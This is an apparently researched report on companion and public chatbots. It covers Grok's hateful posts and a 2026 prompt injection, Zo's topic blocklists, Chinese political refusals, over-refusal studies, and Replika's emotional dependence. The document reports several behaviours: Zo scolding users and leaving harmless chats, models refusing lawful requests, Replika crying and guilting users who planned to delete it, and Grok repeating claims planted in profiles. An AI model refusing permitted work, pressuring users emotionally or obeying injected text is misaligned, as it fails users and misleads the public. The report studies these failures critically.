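According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values in some cases to make a reply more engaging. xAI said they also led it to build on the views in a thread's earlier posts, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. A language model receives those earlier posts as part of its input, so a hostile thread and an instruction to match it were enough to produce hostile replies without any further training.

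Musk and xAI disagreed about how much of the fault lay in the model. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which fits this account. But on 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he complained that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt and that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model.

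Both may be right. The timing supports xAI's claim that the restored instructions triggered the outburst. But the model also had to be capable of writing such posts and prone to writing them when given three vague lines, none of which mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI could have measured how much the model itself contributed by giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models, but it published no such test.

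xAI removed the outdated code, rebuilt the system around it and published Grok's new system prompt. Its account is still a company's description of its own mistake, and it leaves out why no check caught the change before release. This was also not the first such failure. Earlier in 2025 Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, for which the company blamed a rogue employee.

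### Grok in 2026

Grok has continued to cause public scandals. In March 2026, users asked it for "vulgar" posts about football clubs and told it not to hold back. The resulting posts mocked the victims of the Hillsborough, Heysel and Munich air disasters, and the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota, who had died the previous year. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) also describes profane and racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X. According to MyJoyOnline, Grok's replies to some users included the explanation that it had written the posts "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts".

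In this case, Grok failed to refuse. Users openly asked it for cruelty, and it wrote insults under its own name. Tay's repeat command had produced much the same result, though users had to write the insults themselves.

An incident in August 2026 came closer to Tay's echoing. Grok made false and very serious accusations against Musk and called for his assassination. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), based on reporting by the American site Futurism, explains that users had planted the claims in their own profiles and got the model to repeat them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides text where a model will treat it as an instruction or a fact. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok also called the episode a prompt injection. A chatbot's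 explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, since the model generates it the same way as any other reply, but here it agrees with what Futurism found.

### The same stage, a different mechanism

Tay and the Grok of July 2025 had a good deal in common:

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it posted | in public on Twitter | in public on X |
| Intended manner | a cheeky 19-year-old with "zero chill" | blunt and unafraid to offend |
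| How hostile text affected its replies | a repeat command and possibly phrases learned from users | earlier posts in a thread, combined with instructions to match them |
| Time until shutdown | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| What its maker disclosed | "a vulnerability" | the time of the faulty update and the wording of the instructions |
| What happened next | permanent withdrawal, after one accidental return | back online within days |

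In both cases, hostile strangers could influence what a company's bot posted publicly, and the company found the problem only after the posts had appeared. The edgy persona made this worse, because a bot that is meant to be rude has to distinguish a joke from an attack on a minority, which is harder than being polite.

Tay and language models fail through different mechanisms, so they need different remedies. A developer can delete a repeat command or remove bad sentences from a database, but a language model writes new sentences, so it can express the same hatred in words that no filter lists. However, it can usually recognise a slur from its context and decline to answer, which Tay could not do.

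Grok's failure was quicker to repair because xAI could remove the few lines of text that caused it, but those lines had spoiled its replies to everyone overnight. Developers should therefore test a system prompt change as thoroughly as a new model, including on threads full of abuse. Microsoft's Sydney, by contrast, went wrong mainly in long conversations, so testing single replies might not have caught the problem.

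Chatbots still learn from users, though now usually more slowly. Chai and Meta trained their models on users' behaviour, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' ratings, but these companies collected the data first and released a new version later. The delay gives them time to remove material from an organised campaign and to test the new version. If Tay really did learn within hours, its developers did not have that time.

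Most companion products talk to one person at a time, so they are unlikely to fail publicly. They can still fail the way Grok did, because a designer might also ask a friendly character to reflect the user's tone, keep its replies engaging and write like a human. If a user expresses contempt for an ex-wife or for immigrants, a companion with those instructions may express the same contempt, and nobody else will see it. Before release, a developer can test the character on hateful conversations to see whether its replies become more hateful too.

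## What went wrong when whole topics were blocked?

After Tay failed, Microsoft blocked its successor, Zo, from discussing certain subjects. Zo refused to talk or changed the subject whenever a message mentioned Jews, Muslims, the Middle East or a well-known American politician, even if the message was harmless. The blocks shut out people who were only describing their own lives, and they did not stop Zo from calling the Quran violent. Today's language models rarely refuse such harmless messages because they take the whole sentence into account. But Chinese models and some American ones still avoid political subjects they are able to discuss.

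### Zo's forbidden subjects

Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes occasional conversations with Zo from July 2017 to July 2018. When the writer told Zo "I get bullied sometimes", it replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the message was "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo answered that it had "no interest in chatting about religion" or told the user to stop talking about politics.

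Jewish life was off limits too. Zo sent the writer a song and dismissed the reply that it had "played at my bar mitzvah", but answered "We have church on Sunday" with a friendly message about having to work afterwards. Zo also reacted badly to the names Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting, so someone from either country could hardly mention home. If the writer kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation, once with "like im better than u bye".

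One writer's conversations can't show how often this happened to other users. The comparison is still convincing, because adding three words changed Zo's reply from sympathy to a rebuke, and Zo kept reacting this way for most of the year.

Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft about the problem, Zo began trying to change the subject when a user wrote "Jews" or "Arabs", though it still eventually left the conversation. Microsoft would not explain why mentioning a bar mitzvah was a problem, or say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss these subjects.

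Zo shared much of Tay's technology, which could not be relied on to discuss Judaism sensibly, so changing the subject was often the safer choice. But Zo's rebuffs were canned lines, and Microsoft could have made them less rude. Even "I'm not good at talking about this, but I'd like to hear how you are" would have put the blame on the bot instead of the user. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates the severity of refusals on a five-point scale. The top level covers replies that scold the user, block harmless related requests or end the conversation, and Zo did all of these.

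### What still got through

In 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter sent Zo the name of the politician Sarah Palin. According to Neowin, which reprinted the exchange, Zo replied that "people can say some awful things when talking politics so i don't discuss". The reporter then asked what it thought about healthcare. In only its fourth message, Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." When the reporter typed just Osama bin Laden's name, Zo also commented on his capture.

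The question about healthcare contained no religious words for a filter to catch. The reply misspelled "Quran" as "quaran", which a filter searching for the correct spelling would miss. Microsoft did not explain the failure, and its filter may have checked only what users wrote. The company told BuzzFeed News that Zo's personality came from public conversations and some private chats, and the reply reads as if someone had written it in an argument about Islam.

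Microsoft said it had seen no organised attempt to corrupt Zo, so it could not blame trolls this time. It told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had taken action against them. Its stated objection was that they would not encourage people to keep chatting, a standard that treats insulting a religion as the same kind of fault as being dull.

### Why a list of words makes both mistakes

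A blocklist triggers a refusal or a change of subject whenever a listed word appears, whatever the context. Suppose the list contains "Muslim" and "Quran":

| Message | Harmful? | Listed word? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I get bullied for being Muslim" | No | Yes | Blocks it, wrongly |
| "I get bullied for being short" | No | No | Allows it, rightly |
| "Muslims should lose the vote" | Yes | Yes | Blocks it, rightly |
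| "Those people should lose the vote" | Yes | No | Allows it, wrongly |

The filter checks whether a word is present, which is a poor guide to whether the message does harm. Adding "those people" to the list would stop the last message, but it would also block "Those people were so kind to me". Removing "Muslim" would let the bullied user talk but also allow the call to take away Muslims' votes. Quartz gives a harder pair, "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here". Only the pronoun differs, and even people may need to know who is speaking to tell whether the second is hostile.

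Blocking a word can do more harm than good even if the word often appears in abuse. If 1,000 messages contain "Muslim" and 50 of them are hostile, blocking the word also stops 950 harmless messages. Many of those will come from Muslims, who have the most reason to mention their religion, so a filter meant to prevent abuse of a group can silence its members.

Some filters also match parts of words. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a free blocklist for Twitter bots that rejects a tweet if any string of letters in it is on the list. A list that includes a slur for Pakistanis can then block "Pakistan" as well. The list's creator said he was willing to lose a few such words to avoid missing slurs. This does little harm when a bot posts jokes, because readers don't notice a missing tweet. If a companion applies the same list to its users' messages, some users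 can't tell it where their family comes from.

### Can a chatbot avoid racism by avoiding race?

Schlesinger and colleagues argue that blocking words can't separate racist talk from other talk about race. People also talk about race when they discuss music, history, dialect or growing up, and the same word can mean different things depending on who says it. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who described how people in her grandmother's living room took a slur that white people used against them and gave it their own meanings. Naylor thought that getting rid of the word would not get rid of racism. A chatbot that blocks the whole subject does not reduce racism and is no help to people who experience it.

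In September 2017, Schlesinger and colleagues also told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group that draws on First Nations music. Zo remembered the group a few turns later, which impressed them. But when they asked for its opinion, with a typing error in the question, it answered "Choctaw". The Choctaw are a people from the south-east of North America, while the band's members are of Cayuga and Ojibway descent. Schlesinger and colleagues call the reply racist because it treats Indigenous nations as interchangeable. They suspect that Zo had picked a name statistically associated with the topic. A blocklist could not have helped, because "Choctaw" is not an insult, and banning the word would have blocked one more people as a topic.

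The paper suggests three alternatives to blocking. Companies could pay people to build collections of varied, respectful conversation about race. A bot that can't handle a topic could bring in bots with more specialised knowledge. Researchers could also develop neural networks that are easier to adjust after harmful output. The paper tests none of these, and Microsoft could not have adopted them quickly in 2017. The paper's account of the problem has held up better than its idea of a team of specialist bots, since a single language model can now discuss A Tribe Called Red, largely because it has learned from far more text than Zo did.

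### XiaoIce and Chinese politics

In China, both the state and the company had an interest in what a chatbot avoided. In November 2016, CNNMoney and China Digital Times reported that XiaoIce evaded questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and about a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. When a message contained the words "topple the Communist Party", XiaoIce asked whether the user thought it was stupid and said they would take a screenshot of any answer. It also avoided talking about Donald Trump.

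Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Microsoft had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" to give users the best experience. The company would not name the topics, so it did not confirm that the filter was political, although XiaoIce's reported replies leave little doubt that it was.

In the summer of 2017, Tencent removed XiaoIce, despite its filter, from QQ, a messaging service with more than 800 million users. It also removed BabyQ, a chatbot from the Chinese firm Turing Robot. Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017) describes posts in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Another image, which Reuters could not verify, showed a bot calling the political system corrupt and useless. A screenshot showed XiaoIce, called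 XiaoBing in English-language reports, telling a user that its dream was to go to America.

Tencent confirmed the removals and said the bots were undergoing "adjustments", but gave no reason. Liu wrote in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it was unclear whether the government had ordered the removals or Tencent had censored itself.

XiaoBing's answer contained no word that a political blocklist would need to include. It was awkward only as a reply to a question about the "China Dream", Xi's slogan for strengthening the nation. Zo's remark about the Quran also followed a message with no forbidden word in it.

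When Reuters tried the bots that week, they had become more evasive. On its developer's website, BabyQ repeatedly suggested changing the topic. XiaoBing, still running on WeChat, said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics and answered a question about Taiwan by asking, "What are your dark intentions?" When asked for China's population, it gave no number but called China the nation it most deeply loved. That may have been a filter or just a badly chosen sentence, but either way it left a simple factual question unanswered.

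### Unnecessary refusals in language models

In February 2023, a reporter asked Microsoft's new Bing what the Holocaust was. Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023) recounts that Bing first said it did not know how to discuss the topic. In a new window, it began to answer, then deleted its text and refused. Microsoft explained that a second AI checked everything the first one wrote and had removed the answer. The first model was able to explain the Holocaust, but the checker classified the explanation as harmful.

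Such a checker is a classifier that has learned from examples to judge a whole passage, so it can in principle tell a history lesson from Holocaust denial. Language models themselves also learn in post-training to refuse harmful requests. Both can still react too strongly to particular words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. As developers train a model to refuse more harmful requests, it may also refuse harmless ones that look similar. The model has learned to associate "kill" with refusing, even though no one put the word on a list.

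The best current models have largely overcome this problem on the standard tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of harmless prompts from such tests and found the classic tests "close to saturated", leaving little room for improvement. Refusals are also uncommon on a wide range of social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured a refusal rate of 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between July and September 2025, and 1.2% for the newer GPT-5. Some of these refusals may have been justified, so the share of mistakes is probably lower.

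*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that needless refusals persisted in a variety of models and were especially common in complex conversations of several turns, which are more like companion chats than single questions are. The researchers identified the words that triggered each refusal, then tested three remedies on four Llama models: telling the model to ignore those words, rephrasing the message, and reducing the weight the model gave those words. With each method, the models answered many more safe prompts without much loss of safety.

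Models that listen to speech refuse harmless requests more often than text models do. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of harmless spoken requests that seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. These requests were chosen to cause mistakes, so the rate in everyday calls should be much lower. But companion products increasingly offer voice calls, and a company can't assume that a model that handles a sensitive subject well in writing will also do so in speech.

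Extra filters around a model can also bring back refusals that the model itself would not make. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked several models about political figures and found that the consumer version of Google's Gemini refused more often overall because of its safety filters. Tests of a companion therefore need to cover the finished product, not just the model inside it.

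*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses a request, words that would begin a proper answer are often still among its candidates for the next word. The researchers shifted the probabilities towards or away from refusal, depending on the request, without retraining the model. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 10.35% on average over five tests, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. A word list cannot do this, because unblocking a word to let harmless messages through also lets through harmful messages that contain it.

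### Political subjects today

Chinese language models avoid much the same subjects as XiaoIce did. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 2025 model 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

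Pan and Xu also asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong were the reason. If so, a harmless question was blocked because it touched on a sensitive topic, as happened to the Quartz writer with the bar mitzvah. Ernie Bot answered certain questions by suggesting a change of topic, much as BabyQ had in 2017, and then erased the conversation.

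Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models much as Quartz had tested Zo, by changing a few words and leaving the rest alone. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, from criticising a policy to organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, the models refused this often:

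| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. The place name had a huge effect, but the Chinese models did more than match words. They refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They were also more likely to refuse a request to organise people in support of the government than a request to praise it. Liu and colleagues point out that this resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which has concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together.

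The models nevertheless refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues then asked them to classify the requests rather than fulfil them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they recognised such criticism as harmless in this sense 95% of the time. Unlike Zo's filter, which could not distinguish a bullied Muslim from a troll, these models can distinguish a complaint from a call to protest, but they often refuse both. Better understanding of context will not prevent this kind of refusal, and it could help a company censor more precisely.

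Chinese law gives companies a strong reason to be cautious. Since 2023 it has prohibited AI output that undermines "national unity and social stability", among other things. Services offered to the public must also pass a security assessment if they could influence opinion. CEIAS counted 611 generative AI services that had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably an important cause of the refusals, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues could separate its effect from the effects of training data and developers' other choices.

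Some American models have this problem too. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments. In its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), models refused 34% of these requests for five countries that restrict political speech and 14% for five freer ones, although the testers connected from Australia. The test included Chinese-made DeepSeek, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, gives separate results for five American models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so these refusals are avoidable. The test used few prompts, and some of the models already had successors.

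Users often can't find out why a model refused. The Oversight Board saw models refuse to write a flyer criticising a leader, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then write the same flyer about a leader of a freer country. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a government request or company policy has affected an answer, and to name the country concerned.

Such a notice would matter most when the model never openly refuses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, against 2% in English, by pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. A companion can deflect even less noticeably, because changing the subject is normal in friendly conversation. XiaoIce's topic manager changed the subject whenever a chat went stale, so a user who asked about Tiananmen and got a remark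 about music might never have realised that a filter was involved.

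## Did users become dependent, and do they now?

Some users of XiaoIce and Replika said they came to depend on them, and some users of today's companions say the same. Nobody knows what share of users become dependent. Experiments show that talking to a companion can briefly relieve loneliness. Studies over weeks and months have produced conflicting results, and the best year-long study found only small effects.

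Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that is hard to reduce and crowds out other parts of life. Someone can be attached to a chatbot without being dependent on it. They can feel close to it and miss it when it is gone, as people do with pets, and still have friends and sleep well. Most researchers have measured loneliness, wellbeing or time spent, which are easier to measure than dependence but are not the same thing.

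### Seventy-one sessions with XiaoIce

In the excerpts Microsoft published, one man came to prefer XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to. Zhou and colleagues number the sessions and say roughly when they took place, so his pace is easy to work out:

| Period | Sessions | Sessions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Weeks 3–4 | 7 to 20 | 7 |
| Weeks 5–7 | 21 to 42 | 7 |
| Weeks 8–9 | 43 to 71 | 14 or 15 |

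By the end, the user was starting about two conversations a day. In session 42 he told XiaoIce that he had never had such a feeling before, and it answered, "Then, such a feeling starts now." In session 71, after a woman had turned him down, it called him smart, cute and handsome and told him there would be a next time. He was still courting someone, so XiaoIce had not replaced other people in his life. The excerpts stop there, so they don't show whether the extra conversations were the start of dependence or just the result of a bad two weeks.

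In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues warn that XiaoIce has a "perfect" personality that no human could match. They say this could give users unrealistic expectations, so that they "might become addicted" after chatting for a very long time. They also ask whether a user should stay in control if she is harming herself by cutting herself off from everyone but XiaoIce. They answer that users should be in control unless they are likely to harm themselves or others.

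XiaoIce's developers describe safeguards against long sessions and late hours. The bot could force a break, or suggest going to bed if someone tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m. Neither would help a person who talks to the bot for twenty minutes every evening and to nobody else. The developers' main idea for addressing isolation was that XiaoIce should be a "proxy" that helps people meet each other, for example through its group games.

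Zhou and colleagues do not show whether any of this worked, because they report no measure of loneliness, mood or wellbeing. XiaoIce started one popular skill, "Comforting Me for 33 Days", in more than 50 million sessions after detecting an extremely negative mood, but they do not report whether people felt better afterwards. They say XiaoIce helped the woman who had been waiting for a late train regain her confidence after a break-up, but their evidence is that one conversation, in which XiaoIce remarked that it was "addictive to be taken care of and cared about" and she agreed.

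### What the first users said

Independent reporting on XiaoIce supports the warning. A reporter interviewed several devoted users for Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* (2020). They described themselves as lonely, introverted and low in self-esteem. One, who went by Orbiter, said nobody else talked to him. Liu Taolei, who was born with brittle bone disease, started messaging the bot at 16 and called it his first love. Once, when he didn't write as usual, the bot messaged him: "Please message me when you're free. I'm very worried."

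Li Di, chief executive of XiaoIce, by then a separate company, told Sixth Tone that three quarters of its Chinese users were male, about 15% were elderly, and most lived in small towns and villages. He saw comforting marginalised people as part of the company's purpose, and said that XiaoIce would not exist in a perfect social environment. He described the company's new customisable partners as a "rebound" for people still looking for a human partner. Some users had no plans to look for one, but another user, Ming Xuan, still hoped to meet a woman and kept a shelf of books on how to charm women.

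These interviews show that dependence occurred, but a reporter looking for a story about lonely men will find the most attached users. The company had 10 million active users in China in 2021, according to The Independent's *‘Much less demanding and more manageable’*. Even if only 1% of them were dependent, that would be 100,000 people.

The first studies of Replika were mostly favourable. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) collected 4,434 reviews from Google's app store and analysed the 1,854 that mentioned some kind of social support. Of these, 77% described companionship and 45% emotional support, such as being able to talk without fear of judgement. Some users said that practising on Replika had made it easier to open up to people. Because the sample included only reviews that mentioned support, the percentages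 show what kinds of support people got but are weak evidence of how many got any. Companionship came up in about a third of all 4,434 reviews.

Ta and colleagues also surveyed 66 Replika users in spring 2019, recruited without pay through Facebook and Reddit. Two thirds described companionship, while a third said that Replika had made no difference to their lives or that they weren't sure. So even among users keen enough to volunteer for a survey, many used Replika without much effect. Not everyone turned to it out of loneliness, either. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, a later survey, Replika users most often named curiosity and an interest in AI as their reasons for starting.

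Xie and Pentina raised the possibility of dependence in 2022, after interviewing 14 Replika users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) recounts that these users talked to the app every day, for minutes to hours. Some left it open while they worked, and others talked to it before bed or over lunch. Xie and Pentina worried that such attachments might disrupt human relationships and cause distress if the app became unavailable. Their interviews can show how such a habit works, but 14 people are too few to establish how common it is.

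### Users who felt responsible for the bot

For *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues searched Replika's Reddit community for terms related to mental health, such as "lonely", "anxiety" and "therapist". They analysed 582 posts by 500 users, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144.

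Those numbers don't measure how common harm was among users, because the search terms picked out people who were already discussing their mental health, and people often post because something has gone wrong. The study is valuable for its description of how the dependence worked. Laestadius and colleagues borrowed the term "emotional dependence" from research on human couples, where it describes people who hold on to a partner despite finding the relationship harmful, and who put the partner's needs first. Many of these users worried about how Replika felt, a concern that people hooked on a video game don't usually have about the game.

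Replika told users it was lonely and missed them when they were away. One user felt guilty for not talking to it enough and imagined it sitting by the phone. Another told Replika about a plan to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the community how to cope with the guilt. Some Replikas said they were depressed. Users believed the bot mirrored what they told it, so one felt "extreme guilt" for having raised a depressed Replika. That user could not delete it, though, because it was their best friend. Others called their Replika clingy or compared it to an abusive partner.

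Many of these users knew that Replika was software. One wrote that "she's not real" and also that the two of them really loved each other. Requiring a notice that the user is talking to an AI is sensible for other reasons, but it would probably have done little to reduce the guilt.

Lonely users in this study generally said they had come to Replika because they were already lonely. Without Replika, some may have had no one to talk to. By 2022 Replika combined scripts with a language model based on GPT-3, so some of the later posts may describe a system closer to today's companions than to the XiaoIce of 2014.

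### Why surveys of heavy users can't settle the question

Surveys often find that people who use companions heavily are lonelier than others. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If 20% of the lonely adults and 10% of the rest become heavy users, there will be 120 heavy users, 40 of them lonely. In a survey, 33% of heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. Now suppose that the chatbot relieves the loneliness of 10 of those 40. Heavy users would still be lonelier than everyone else, at 25% compared with 18%, so the chatbot would look harmful even though it had reduced loneliness.

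A Stanford study of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found lower wellbeing among companion users with small social networks, as ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports. The chatbot may not be the cause, because people with few friends may have both a greater need for a chatbot and lower wellbeing whether they use one or not. News coverage still tended to treat it as the cause. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) concluded that companions were not an effective long-term solution to loneliness.

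Following people over time helps but does not remove the problem. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar non-users. Over time, the Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness and depression. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls this one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. Its weak point is the matching, because people may start using a companion when their lives are already getting worse. The 18 users interviewed for the study often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If someone installs Replika the week after a separation and has not mentioned the separation on Reddit, the researchers will match them with someone whose life is going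 well, and the grief will look like an effect of the app.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that companions help people covers the hour or so in which they are used. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. The average score was 36.6 before a conversation and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. People had expected a drop of only 4.4 points.

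Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in a control group that did not talk to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring, so part of any improvement over the week probably came from taking part in a study. The relief from each conversation also tended to shrink over the week. De Freitas, summarising the work in 2026, writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions", which suggests that a companion relieves loneliness temporarily without treating its cause.

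Talking to the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason was that people felt heard. An older bot that answered the wrong question was unlikely to have that effect.

Over a longer period, a stranger may help more than a chatbot. De Freitas describes an experiment in which people texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. The peers had first met briefly in person, which may have helped, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But a fellow student can also introduce someone to other students, which no chatbot in these experiments could do.

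### Trials lasting several weeks

To find out whether companions cause loneliness, researchers have to choose at random who uses one. Three trials have done something like this for three or four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes one run at Princeton. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. The largest, from the Munich economic research network CESifo, took place in France, and Fortune reported its results in August 2026.

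| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | a companion chatbot and word games | no significant effect on social health or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | nine ways of using GPT-4o | no significant differences between the nine |
| CESifo, in Fortune | 12,365 | 28 days | personal conversations with AI and ordinary life | pleasant conversations, but more loneliness |

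The MIT and OpenAI trial is the most often cited, and it is easy to misread because everyone in it used the chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without it. Its nine groups combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, whose model they were testing, and a group without AI would have been a harder test of the product.

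The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between the groups. For example, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage faded with heavy use. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported no significant effects of the mode or the kind of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and more emotional dependence. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so this finding is observational, and lonely participants may simply have talked more.

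Guingrich and Graziano's comparison with word games is better, because both groups had something to do on a screen every day. Their result is reassuring about large effects, but in a simple comparison of two equal groups, a trial of 183 people will usually miss a difference below about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). They also found that people with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and that people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater influence on their relationships with family and friends. So the chatbot may have affected people differently even though the trial found no average effect.

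With more than 12,000 people, the French trial could detect differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, so it may have picked up an effect too small for the Princeton trial to detect. It also had a group that didn't use AI, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. This makes it the best evidence so far that personal conversations with a chatbot can increase loneliness, rather than just attract lonely people. But the increase may have come from the task itself. Having to talk about their private life every day for a month could make anyone more aware of what is missing from it, even if they wrote in a diary instead. A future trial would also need a diary group to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the task. People who are told to confide in an AI may also react differently from those who choose to.

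De Freitas also reviews a six-week trial with more positive results. College students who used a wellness companion reported better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students without it. An app that supports university life may well have different effects from one that plays a jealous girlfriend, so an average effect across all companions has limited use.

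### A year with a companion

Two longer studies followed people who used chatbots by choice. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months to test whether each predicted the other. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt afterwards.

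Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other. But the result calls for caution because it depends on how one measures loneliness. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that Folk and Dunn warned against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It is the closest anyone has come to a long-term study of dependence on a companion product. People who had made chatbots a larger part of their daily lives at the start used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves a year later. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 217 described the relationship in terms of companionship, up from 173 at the start. This suggests that people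 can come to use chatbots for companionship without having looked for it.

But 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped, and people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to have continued than the others. If companionship usually led to dependence, they should have found it harder to stop.

Heavier use also went with lower wellbeing, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to users spending less time with other people in person. Their own figures suggest a smaller role for it. They estimate the effect that runs through in-person contact by multiplying two numbers, both in standard deviations:

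−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The −0.17 is the difference in time spent with others in person for each standard deviation of heavier chatbot use, and the 0.14 is the difference in wellbeing for each standard deviation of extra time with others. A further −0.06 of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing was not explained by in-person contact. This remainder was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the explained part. Seeing less of other people therefore accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link, which is small overall.

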